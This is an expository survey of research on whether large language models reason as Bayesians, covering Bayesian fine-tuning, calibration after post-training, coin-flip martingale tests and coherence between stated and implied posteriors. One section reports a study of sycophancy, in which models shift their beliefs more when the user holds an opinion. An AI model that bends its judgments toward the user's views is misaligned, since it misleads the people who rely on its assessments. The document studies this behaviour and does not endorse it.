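*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user can strongly or weakly prefer high or low values of each feature, or have no preference, which gives 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all. The Bayesian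 Assistant, an ordinary program, starts by giving each possible user equal probability and updates these probabilities exactly using Bayes' rule.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on conversations in which the recommendations were either the user's true choices or the Bayesian Assistant's best guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after one round and five rounds. Random guessing scores 33%, and the Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% to 81%.

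| Model | No fine-tuning | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Assistant's guesses teach a model better than the correct answers do. With unlimited data, the log-loss argument implies that training on true choices would also produce the right posterior predictive. But Qiu and colleagues had only ten conversations per user, or about 31,000 recommendations in all. Early in a conversation, the true choice depends on preferences that the record does not yet reveal, so much of the training signal is noise. The Assistant's guess depends only on the record, so a model can learn the pattern from fewer examples. The researchers themselves suggest that the guesses teach a model to maintain uncertainty.

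The skill carried over to other tasks without further training. The fine-tuned Gemma chose the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 37% for the original model and 53% for the version trained on true choices. On a shopping task with real products, the same three models chose correctly 73%, 54% and 61% of the time, respectively.

Tests with 500 people as users distinguished a good prior from good updating. The original models did well from the first round, probably because most people like cheap flights, but only the fine-tuned models improved from round to round. The Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that users choose consistently, did worse with these users than the models that had learned from it. All these models date from 2024, and the researchers left open whether reasoning models would benefit too.

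### Inside the fine-tuned model

A model can copy a Bayesian's choices without computing a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the Gemma models from the flight study and set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker:

- R1: it makes the recommendations that Bayes' rule supports.
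- R2: its internal activity encodes the correct beliefs.
- R3: its recommendations depend on those encoded beliefs.
- R4: it turns beliefs into choices as an expected-utility calculation would.

On R1, the model trained on the Assistant's guesses agreed with the Assistant in 84% of cases, and the model trained on true choices agreed in 69%. Shuffling the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%.

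The guess-trained model gave its pick an average probability of 0.74, whereas the Assistant gave its own top flight only 0.46. The model was not necessarily overconfident, because its picks were right about 76% of the time in Qiu and colleagues' test. The Assistant's top flight is right 81% of the time, far more often than 0.46 suggests, because the 0.46 comes from a formula that converts expected utilities into probabilities. The model trained on true choices gave its pick an average of 0.72 but was right only about 61% of the time.

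For R2, Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to read the Assistant's beliefs using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the models' internal activity. From the middle layers on, the probes recovered the beliefs held before the last round with a KL divergence of 0.25 for the guess-trained model and 0.40 for the other. A uniform guess scores between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and the probes did little better on the original Gemma. In conversations where some of the user's choices were random, the decoded beliefs of both fine-tuned models were too certain. The researchers suspect that this error comes from the probes, which they had fitted only to consistent users.

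To test R3, the researchers edited the model's activity. For each feature, they averaged the activity over the 500 conversations with the most extreme belief, for instance that the user wants a low price. They then blended this average into the model's activity on other conversations and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Assistant's would have. A model that ignored the edit would score about 0.5. The guess-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52. A random edit of the same size barely changed the answers.

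This is limited evidence that the model acts on its beliefs. The edit had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens because changing a single layer and token had no effect. An edit that broad may also carry over other things the 500 conversations share. The researchers also chose the layers and tokens to suit the guess-trained model, which may understate the other model's score.

To test R4, they fed each model's decoded beliefs into the Assistant's own formula. Agreement with the Assistant rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the guess-trained model, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the one trained on true choices. The guess-trained model thus already uses most of what it encodes, and its remaining errors would come mainly from imperfect beliefs. However, the error in a model's decoded beliefs did not predict how far its choice probabilities differed from the Assistant's, which fits this explanation less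 well. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the guess-trained model fully meets R1 and R2 and partly meets R3 and R4.

### What post-training does to calibration

The log-loss argument applies to networks trained to predict data as accurately as possible. Developers change this objective before they release a language model. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but from a chosen set of example answers. Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards answers that a program has checked are correct.

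Before these steps, models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. On mathematics problems, they lost this calibration if they reasoned step by step first, as agents usually do before they act.

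Post-training usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. The standard chat format brought the total increase to 15.8%. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors through the training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning alone increased them from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers. In the Mistral and Llama families, preference training and reinforcement learning increased them by a factor of up to 13.7.

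*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) seems to disagree about supervised fine-tuning. It trained Qwen3-4B with different methods on identical data and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration after DPO and reinforcement learning. The choice of data probably explains the disagreement. In that experiment, the model learned from correct labels for the kinds of question it would face, so predicting them accurately also meant being calibrated. General instruction data consist of fluent, confident answers to other questions, and a model can predict those well without learning how often it is wrong.

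A more basic problem with reinforcement learning is that the reward can favour certainty even when the evidence does not. Suppose a model earns one point for correctly guessing the next flip after two heads, when the correct probability of heads is 0.765. It earns 0.765² + 0.235² = 0.64 points on average if it says "heads" 76.5% of the time, but 0.765 if it always says "heads". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this effect in language models, which come to place most of their probability on a single answer.

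Many training recipes also penalize KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the probability of "heads" still rises from 0.765 to 0.998.

How developers score models adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy.

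Researchers can train for calibration directly. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, the model states an answer and its confidence, and loses reward if the confidence is too high or too low. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that the training signals for accuracy and calibration can conflict when one objective combines them. Their method separates the two and greatly reduces overconfidence while keeping the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate readout of the model's confidence and reports gains in accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

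These methods correct a model's reported confidence, but agents such as He and colleagues' Planner explore by sampling actions from the model's probabilities. A model could correctly report 76.5% confidence in "heads" and still output "heads" every time. A Planner built on it would lose the exploration that sampling provides and could get stuck on the safe subgoal, as in the earlier example.

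## Testing predictions on coin flips and other order-free data

Researchers don't need to know an ordinary language model's prior to test whether it follows Bayes' rule, because some consequences of the rule hold for every prior. A model that violates them isn't following Bayes' rule with any prior. Coin flips are a convenient test because their order carries no information.

### Two properties that hold for every prior

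Exchangeability means that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as heads-tails-heads. A Bayesian who considers only such coins meets this condition because, under each hypothesis, the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor per flip, and the order of the factors doesn't matter.

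De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If a sequence could go on forever and is exchangeable, then there is a prior over distributions p such that

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over the prior of p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ)

So any forecaster whose predictions are exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over coins with fixed biases. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies the theorem to transformers and notes that it covers only those with exchangeable predictions.

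Exchangeability implies the martingale property, meaning that the expected future belief equals the present belief. In the example of the coin with two possible biases, the correct forecast after two heads is 0.765. Another head would raise it to 0.791 and a tail would lower it to 0.680. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, these forecasts average 13/17 × 0.791 + 4/17 × 0.680 = 0.765, so imagining the next flip does not change the forecast on average.

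The half-weight reasoner fails this test. Its forecast of 0.680 would become 0.733 after another head and 0.600 after a tail, which average 0.691. It also gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.096 and heads-tails-heads 0.100, although its forecasts depend only on the number of heads and tails so far, so ignoring the order of past flips is not enough. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a theorem by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini that gives the full requirement. The forecast must not depend on the order of past observations, and the joint probability of the next two observations must not depend on their order.

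Passing both tests doesn't establish posterior alignment. The forecaster who is sure that every coin lands heads 90% of the time passes them perfectly.

### Imagined patients

Falck and colleagues explain the martingale property using the example of a clinical trial. A company compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 in each group, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, it considers stopping early. It gives a language model the first 50 results, has it generate results for the other 50 patients, repeats this many times and averages the outcomes.

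The imagined patients add no evidence, so the average prediction for patient 51 should be the same whether the model makes it directly or first fills in patients 52 to 100. If the average changes, the model has in effect learned from data it made up. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". An agent that adds imagined results to its prompt while planning would have the same problem.

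### Results on models from 2020 to 2023

Falck and colleagues used three kinds of data:

- coin flips, written as 1 and 0, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1
- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- invented patient records, in which a disease affected 70% of patients with fever and 30% of those without

The models were told in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from one distribution. For the coin flips and numbers, they received 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated half or twice that number of new ones, usually in 200 separate runs.

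The first test statistic is the average of the first half of each run minus the average of the second half. The second multiplies each value by the difference between the next value and the one k steps later, and averages the products. For a model with the martingale property, both statistics are zero on average. Falck and colleagues compared the results with 95% intervals from a Bayesian simulation with a vague prior. The choice of prior hardly matters, since for the coins a prior that strongly favoured 0 moved the intervals by only about 0.0001.

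On short runs of coin flips, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3 model mostly stayed within the intervals, while GPT-4 fell outside them for two of the three coins. More models failed when the runs were twice as long as the record. The researchers tried runs ten times as long as the record only with open models, and the flips drifted steadily towards 1.

On other data, models deviated from Bayesian behavior even in short runs. When they were given 100 numbers around −1 and generated 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 failed. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.711, which no prior can explain. A Bayesian who knows that the noise has a variance of 1 must predict a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

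A third test measured uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from the flips generated in each run and taking the interquartile range of these estimates across runs. For a Bayesian, this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it halves when the data quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on short records. Only a strong prior concentrated near the true bias could explain this overconfidence, but such a prior would also make the range too narrow on long records, where GPT-3.5's range was too wide.

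For an agent, the long-run failures are less serious than the short-run ones, which appear even over realistic horizons. Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model goes wrong on 1% of flips, it has a 39% chance of at least one error in 50 flips and an 87% chance in 200. But RAFA searched only two to four steps ahead in the two experiments described earlier, so few such errors would accumulate.

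GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still failed some of the tests.

### A biased prior or a short memory

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the error to the prior. They asked small open models for a coin flip in 50 wordings, and every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the base models, which generally still gave heads a probability of 60–80%. Showing them three flips improved their forecasts significantly, although even after 100 flips the forecasts did not fully match the true bias.

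A wrong prior could produce this pattern, since its influence fades only gradually. But another of Gupta and colleagues' results points to a faulty update. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted the forecasts with the rule

α ← γα + 1 after heads (γα after tails), β ← γβ + 1 after tails (γβ after heads), forecast of heads = α/(α + β)

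With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a fixed coin with a beta prior. With γ below 1, older flips lose influence, and the total evidence α + β levels off at 1/(1 − γ). The best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so the models behaved as if they had only 1.4 to 11 flips' worth of evidence. Instruction tuning reduced γ from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral 7B.

Any prior over fixed coins gives γ = 1, so changing that prior cannot explain this forgetting. A prior that allows the coin to change would justify some of it. This coin did change, so the fit may overstate how much the models forget when a coin stays the same. But a memory of 1.4 flips would be justified only if the coin changed almost constantly.

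Forgetting would be a problem for an agent because RAFA's bound stays sublinear only if forecast errors shrink with experience. Under this rule with γ = 0.88, forecasts for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.10, however long the record grows.

### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exchangeable but argue that this matters only to the extent that it worsens predictions. Let b be the correct forecast, q_g the model's forecast when it reads the record in order g, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all orders. They prove that

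average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J, which is never negative, is the cost of relying on one arbitrary order. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.765 and the model gives 0.70 for one order and 0.83 for the other. The average KL divergence is then about 0.012 nats, but the averaged forecast is almost exactly right, so J accounts for nearly all the error.

Part of the order sensitivity comes from position encodings, which Müller and colleagues removed from their networks. These encodings allow the same flip to count differently in position 1 and position 40. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with and without position encodings. The variance of the forecasts across orderings was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with the encodings, and zero to within numerical precision without them in a design that otherwise ignores order.

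Those variances are much smaller than the 5 × 10⁻³ for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. Position encoding makes order sensitivity possible, but training seems to determine how large it is. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this reading. Its decoder, trained on statistical tasks, was barely affected by reordering, although nothing in its design guarantees that.

Chlon and colleagues also changed the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to be in the same position. The variance across orderings fell about 21-fold. However, removing the signals after training is a poor fix because it made the model slightly less accurate, raising the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636.

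Averaging works better on coin flips. After 256 flips in a single order, Qwen2.5-14B had a KL error of 0.011 bits and a total variation distance of about 0.034. With the constants used earlier, RAFA's extra regret term would be about 1.3T, so the bound would be vacuous even though the log loss is nearly optimal. Averaging over orderings reduced the KL error to 0.001 bits. (Chlon and colleagues measured the averaged error in the opposite direction, and mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into both.)

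The averaged error also fell between 16 and 256 flips, by a factor of 12 for the 14B model and 7 for the 7B model. RAFA's √T rate requires a KL error that falls like 1/t, which would be a factor of 16 over this range, so the 14B model comes fairly close. On a harder task, continuing a sequence of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, the 7B model was still off by 0.13 bits after 100 pairs in a single order.

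But averaging over orderings cannot correct every faulty update. The half-weight reasoner gives the same forecast for every ordering, so J is zero and averaging leaves its error at 0.0174 nats. Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed data before each run of their martingale tests, so the violations they found were not caused by one unlucky order. Averaging may still reduce such violations. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* found that permuting the examples brought a model's direct forecasts closer to those it made after seeing additional imagined data.

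Averaging over orderings is also valid only when the order carries no information. RAFA's memory buffer meets this condition, so an agent could average over shuffled copies of it, which would take one model call per copy. Longer records won't necessarily remove the effect of order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that as examples are added, accuracy varies more across orderings when the examples include step-by-step reasoning, but less on tasks without reasoning.

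### Beliefs that drift and then settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one reply, with its earlier answers in context. A Bayesian learns nothing from its own guesses, so its probabilities would stay constant on average. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

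Kim and colleagues compare this early phase to the warm-up period of a simulation and treat the later distribution as the model's true belief. That interpretation is doubtful, because the martingale property requires the average to stay where it started, not just to settle somewhere. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when the researchers used its long-run answer frequencies. (The prompt for repeated answers was also different, which may explain part of the drop.)

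Kim and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to ask the question several times separately and put the answers into the prompt as "seeds". Five seeds reduced the drift and restored the accuracy to 78%. The second is to fine-tune the model so that its forecast of an early answer matches its forecast of a later one, with the later forecast held fixed as the target. They prove that if the KL divergence between these forecasts is at most ε, the remaining martingale violation is at most a constant times √ε.

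| Expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Fine-tuning with seeds improved calibration on all three tests compared with asking the question directly, but using seeds without fine-tuning made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not ensure calibration, and they warn that their method stabilizes false beliefs as well as true ones. They gave the model no new evidence between answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning helps it update correctly.

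### How much 64 flips are worth

Larger models are not consistently closer to Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips each. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts often overshot towards 0 or 1. A prior that allows only extremely biased coins could explain the overshooting. The forecasts also depended on whether the flips arrived in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation, which no prior over coins explains, though this difference was smaller in larger models.

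Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested newer models for something that a single forecast can't reveal, which is how much evidence the model treats it as having. They gave models either a record of flips or a summary of its counts, added 16 new flips, and calculated

weight = 16 × (influence of the old proportion of heads) / (influence of the new proportion)

A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives 64 flips a weight of 64 in either form. Suppose 32 of them were heads. The Bayesian would then forecast a 0.5 probability of heads, and so would someone who treats the 64 flips as only 20 or as 151. If 12 of the next 16 flips are heads, the correct forecast becomes 0.549, but the person who treats the old flips as 20 would forecast 0.605, and the one who treats them as 151 would forecast 0.524.

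Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 flips and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question, even when both wordings had the same correct answer.

Reasoning made a large difference. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave both the summary and the record a weight between 58 and 67. A model that miscounted answered from the wrong total. Among the leading proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55–73% of the record's weight.

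These results matter for agents that condense their history, such as RAFA, whose Critic received a summary of each failed episode in household tasks instead of the full record. Even a summary that leaves the current forecast unchanged can make the agent respond too strongly or too weakly to what happens next. Li and colleagues add that no constant correction would help, because the direction of the error varies between models.

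### Which failures break posterior alignment

| Failure | Removed by a different prior? | Removed by averaging over orderings? |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring heads before any flips | Yes | No |
| Different forecasts for the same flips in another order | No | Yes |
| Forgetting older flips | Not if the coin is fixed | Mostly, on long records |
| Predicting less variance than the known noise | No | No |
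| Drifting on self-generated data | No | Not by reshuffling the observed data |
| Giving a record and its summary different weights | No | No |

Averaging forecasts over different orderings of the flips reduces the effect of forgetting, because every flip is among the most recent in some orderings. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, the averaged forecast on a long record is almost exactly the overall share of heads.

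A wrong prior violates RAFA's assumption as written, but the theorem still applies if its prior is replaced with the model's own. The bound then limits regret averaged over environments drawn from the model's prior, which may differ from the ones the agent faces. A model whose forecasts depend on the order of the data can't satisfy posterior alignment, but an agent that averages those forecasts still might. Too little variance, drift on self-generated data and weights that depend on the form of the evidence all violate posterior alignment outright. Written counts of heads and tails can correct the weights in a coin problem because those two numbers summarize all the evidence, but few of an agent's tasks have such a short summary.

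## Comparing belief changes with the model's own prior and likelihood

The coin tests work because the data have a known structure, which few of an agent's tasks have. For example, nobody knows the correct probability that a half-finished negotiation will end in a deal. Researchers can still test a model on such questions by asking for its prior and likelihoods, computing the posterior that these imply, and comparing it with the model's stated posterior.

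### Four answers about one negotiation

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 0.6 probability of ending in a deal. The buyer then asks about delivery dates. According to the model, buyers ask this in 50% of the negotiations that end in a deal and in 20% of the others. These three numbers imply a posterior of

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30/0.38 ≈ 0.789

But when asked directly how likely a deal is after such a question, the model answers 0.70. That answer multiplies the odds of a deal by only 1.56, while the model's own numbers imply a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the model made 48% of the implied update.

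At least one of the four answers must be wrong, whatever prior a Bayesian starts from, but the test doesn't show which. For example, if buyers actually ask about delivery in 32% of failed negotiations, the stated 0.70 is right and the likelihood is wrong.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six models, with questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The root-mean-square gap between the stated and implied posteriors ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. These gaps are large compared with the average forecast error of 0.025 to 0.05 at which RAFA's bound becomes vacuous, although errors in the likelihoods may account for some of the gap.

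The result also depends on how researchers ask their questions. When Atwell and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true, instead of asking for a percentage, its gap rose from 0.20 to 0.42. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models updated in a nearly Bayesian way in a scenario about doctors and nurses, but that question order substantially changed their stated posteriors.

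### Correlation and the size of updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid asking for numbers. They read the probabilities that a network assigns to pieces of text. After some conversation about literature, for instance, they measure how probable the network finds "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as endings to "My favourite author is". They measure this again after adding "I prefer reading social observers", and also measure how probable that sentence is after each author's name. For two candidate answers c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

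expected update = log[ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log[ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log[ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

Under Bayes' rule, a model's observed belief updates equal the updates expected from its own prior and likelihood. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected updates, here over 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and conversation. The gradient is the slope of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones, and should be 1. Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families, and the table compares a small and a large model from each.

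| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models, the BCC rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.906). It also rose significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks. None of the models was instruction-tuned, and the largest is small by current standards.

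A high BCC doesn't mean that the updates have the right size, because multiplying every update by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. The half-weight reasoner, for example, has a perfect BCC of 1 but a gradient of 0.5. The gradient equals the BCC times the ratio of the spread of the observed updates to the spread of the expected updates. For the largest Qwen model, this ratio is about 0.65.

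The models' updates are too inconsistent to be explained by underweighting all evidence equally, an error that Jaiswal and colleagues showed is fairly mild for a Thompson sampler. A BCC of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance in the observed updates unexplained, and even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction in 24% of cases. Some of this inconsistency may come from the measurement. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its wording, and Imran and colleagues found smaller gradients for less probable evidence.

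The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. An earlier abstract by Imran and colleagues used the average squared difference between the two updates and reported that larger models were less coherent. They later rejected this measure because a model that assigns all text equal probability gets a perfect score. Suppose one model should update by 0.2 but doesn't update at all, while another should update by 2 and updates by 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25, so the model that didn't update scores better.

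### Coherence in long games

An agent has to keep updating its beliefs over many rounds. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured the BCC round by round in three kinds of game, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly plays a two-action game against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt includes how often each type plays each action, so the model doesn't have to supply the likelihoods.

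The researchers used a linear probe to decode the model's internal belief about the opponent from the network's activity, and compared it with the belief the model stated when asked. Internal beliefs about hidden facts of the games were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the belief about a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

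Internal updates were also much more coherent in the early rounds, but both kinds became less coherent later. The BCC of internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game, and by turn 3 of both a poker game and a hidden-impostor game. In the simple game, Llama's gradient started near 1 and then dropped.

Growing certainty can't justify this decline. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 20%, each A should add log 4 to the log odds, whether it comes in the first round or the tenth. The decline may still do an agent little harm. Near certainty, going from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large a step in log odds as going from 0.50 to 0.67, so a model (or a probe) can miss most of a late update and still have nearly the right probability. The decline is more dangerous when the early evidence was misleading. In Llama's internal activity, the opponent's first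 and latest moves were the easiest to decode and the middle ones the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end.

### Updates moved by a user's opinion

A model may also give evidence too much weight because of who supplied it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is hard to distinguish from learning because a user's opinion can be real evidence. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared three prompts. One contained only the evidence, another added that a named third person expected the outcome, and the last replaced that person with "I".

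All six models moved significantly further towards the outcome when the opinion was the user's than when it was a stranger's. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the extra shift was 0.069 in log odds, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.517. For Llama 3.2 1B it was 1.163, enough to raise it from 0.50 to 0.76. A small difference could be rational, because a user may know more about the situation than a stranger does, but a difference as large as Llama's is hard to justify that way.

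Sycophancy can narrow the gap between the stated and implied posteriors. If the user in the negotiation example expects a deal and the model's answer rises from 0.70 to 0.78, it is almost exactly the implied 0.789, though for a bad reason. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophantic shifts usually reduced the error where models had updated too little and increased it where they had updated too much. The increase is true by definition, because raising an answer that is already too high makes it worse. The implied posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so the measure would count even a justified response to a well-informed user as an error.

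The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers best fitted its priors and likelihoods. This reduced the gap, and the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120. However, the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the model still followed opinions, but whose opinion it was made less difference. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, left an extra shift of 0.408 for a user's opinion and 0.294 for a third person's.

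### Reasoning that entrenches an opinion

By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict the direction of a Bayesian's next update from the current belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this on written reasoning by fitting a line across many questions:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1 per reasoning step, the gap between beliefs of 0.7 and 0.4 on two similar questions would grow from 0.30 to 0.33 in one step, and to 0.48 after five.

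Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered forecasting questions, debated contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, but debate didn't remove entrenchment in paper decisions.

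Random mistakes by the judge can't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates a first belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down.

A positive score could also arise from sound reasoning if the first guesses were too close to 50%. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.6 on questions where the answer is "yes" 80% of the time, and at 0.4 on questions where it is "yes" 20% of the time. If careful research then reveals every answer, the average belief rises by 0.2 in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second. The score is 2 even though the research was perfect. But such research would make forecasts more accurate, and He, Shirado and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. They did not establish this link for paper decisions.

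These experiments studied models' own reasoning, but an agent mostly has to respond to new outside evidence. Models may make the opposite error with such evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new measurements rather than staying too close to their priors.

### Probabilities written as words

Better training might reduce all these failures. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that it won't reduce one kind of incoherence, because a language model chooses a probability the same way it chooses any other word, by how likely it is to come next.

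Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model is torn between three views:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. A model that always gives its most likely answer follows the first view when asked about A and B in separate conversations, giving 30% and 40%. When asked about "A or B", it gives 30%, because the second and third views both give that answer and have a combined weight of 0.6. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it loses $40 whatever happens. Bayesian model averaging would give the coherent answers in the last row. Goldstein adds that choosing answers at random according to their weights doesn't help, because the model's answers would then be inconsistent from one conversation to the next.

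The argument assumes that the model's answers to differently worded questions all come from the same underlying views, and that the model is uncertain enough that no single view has most of the weight. Goldstein expects models to remain this uncertain however large they become.

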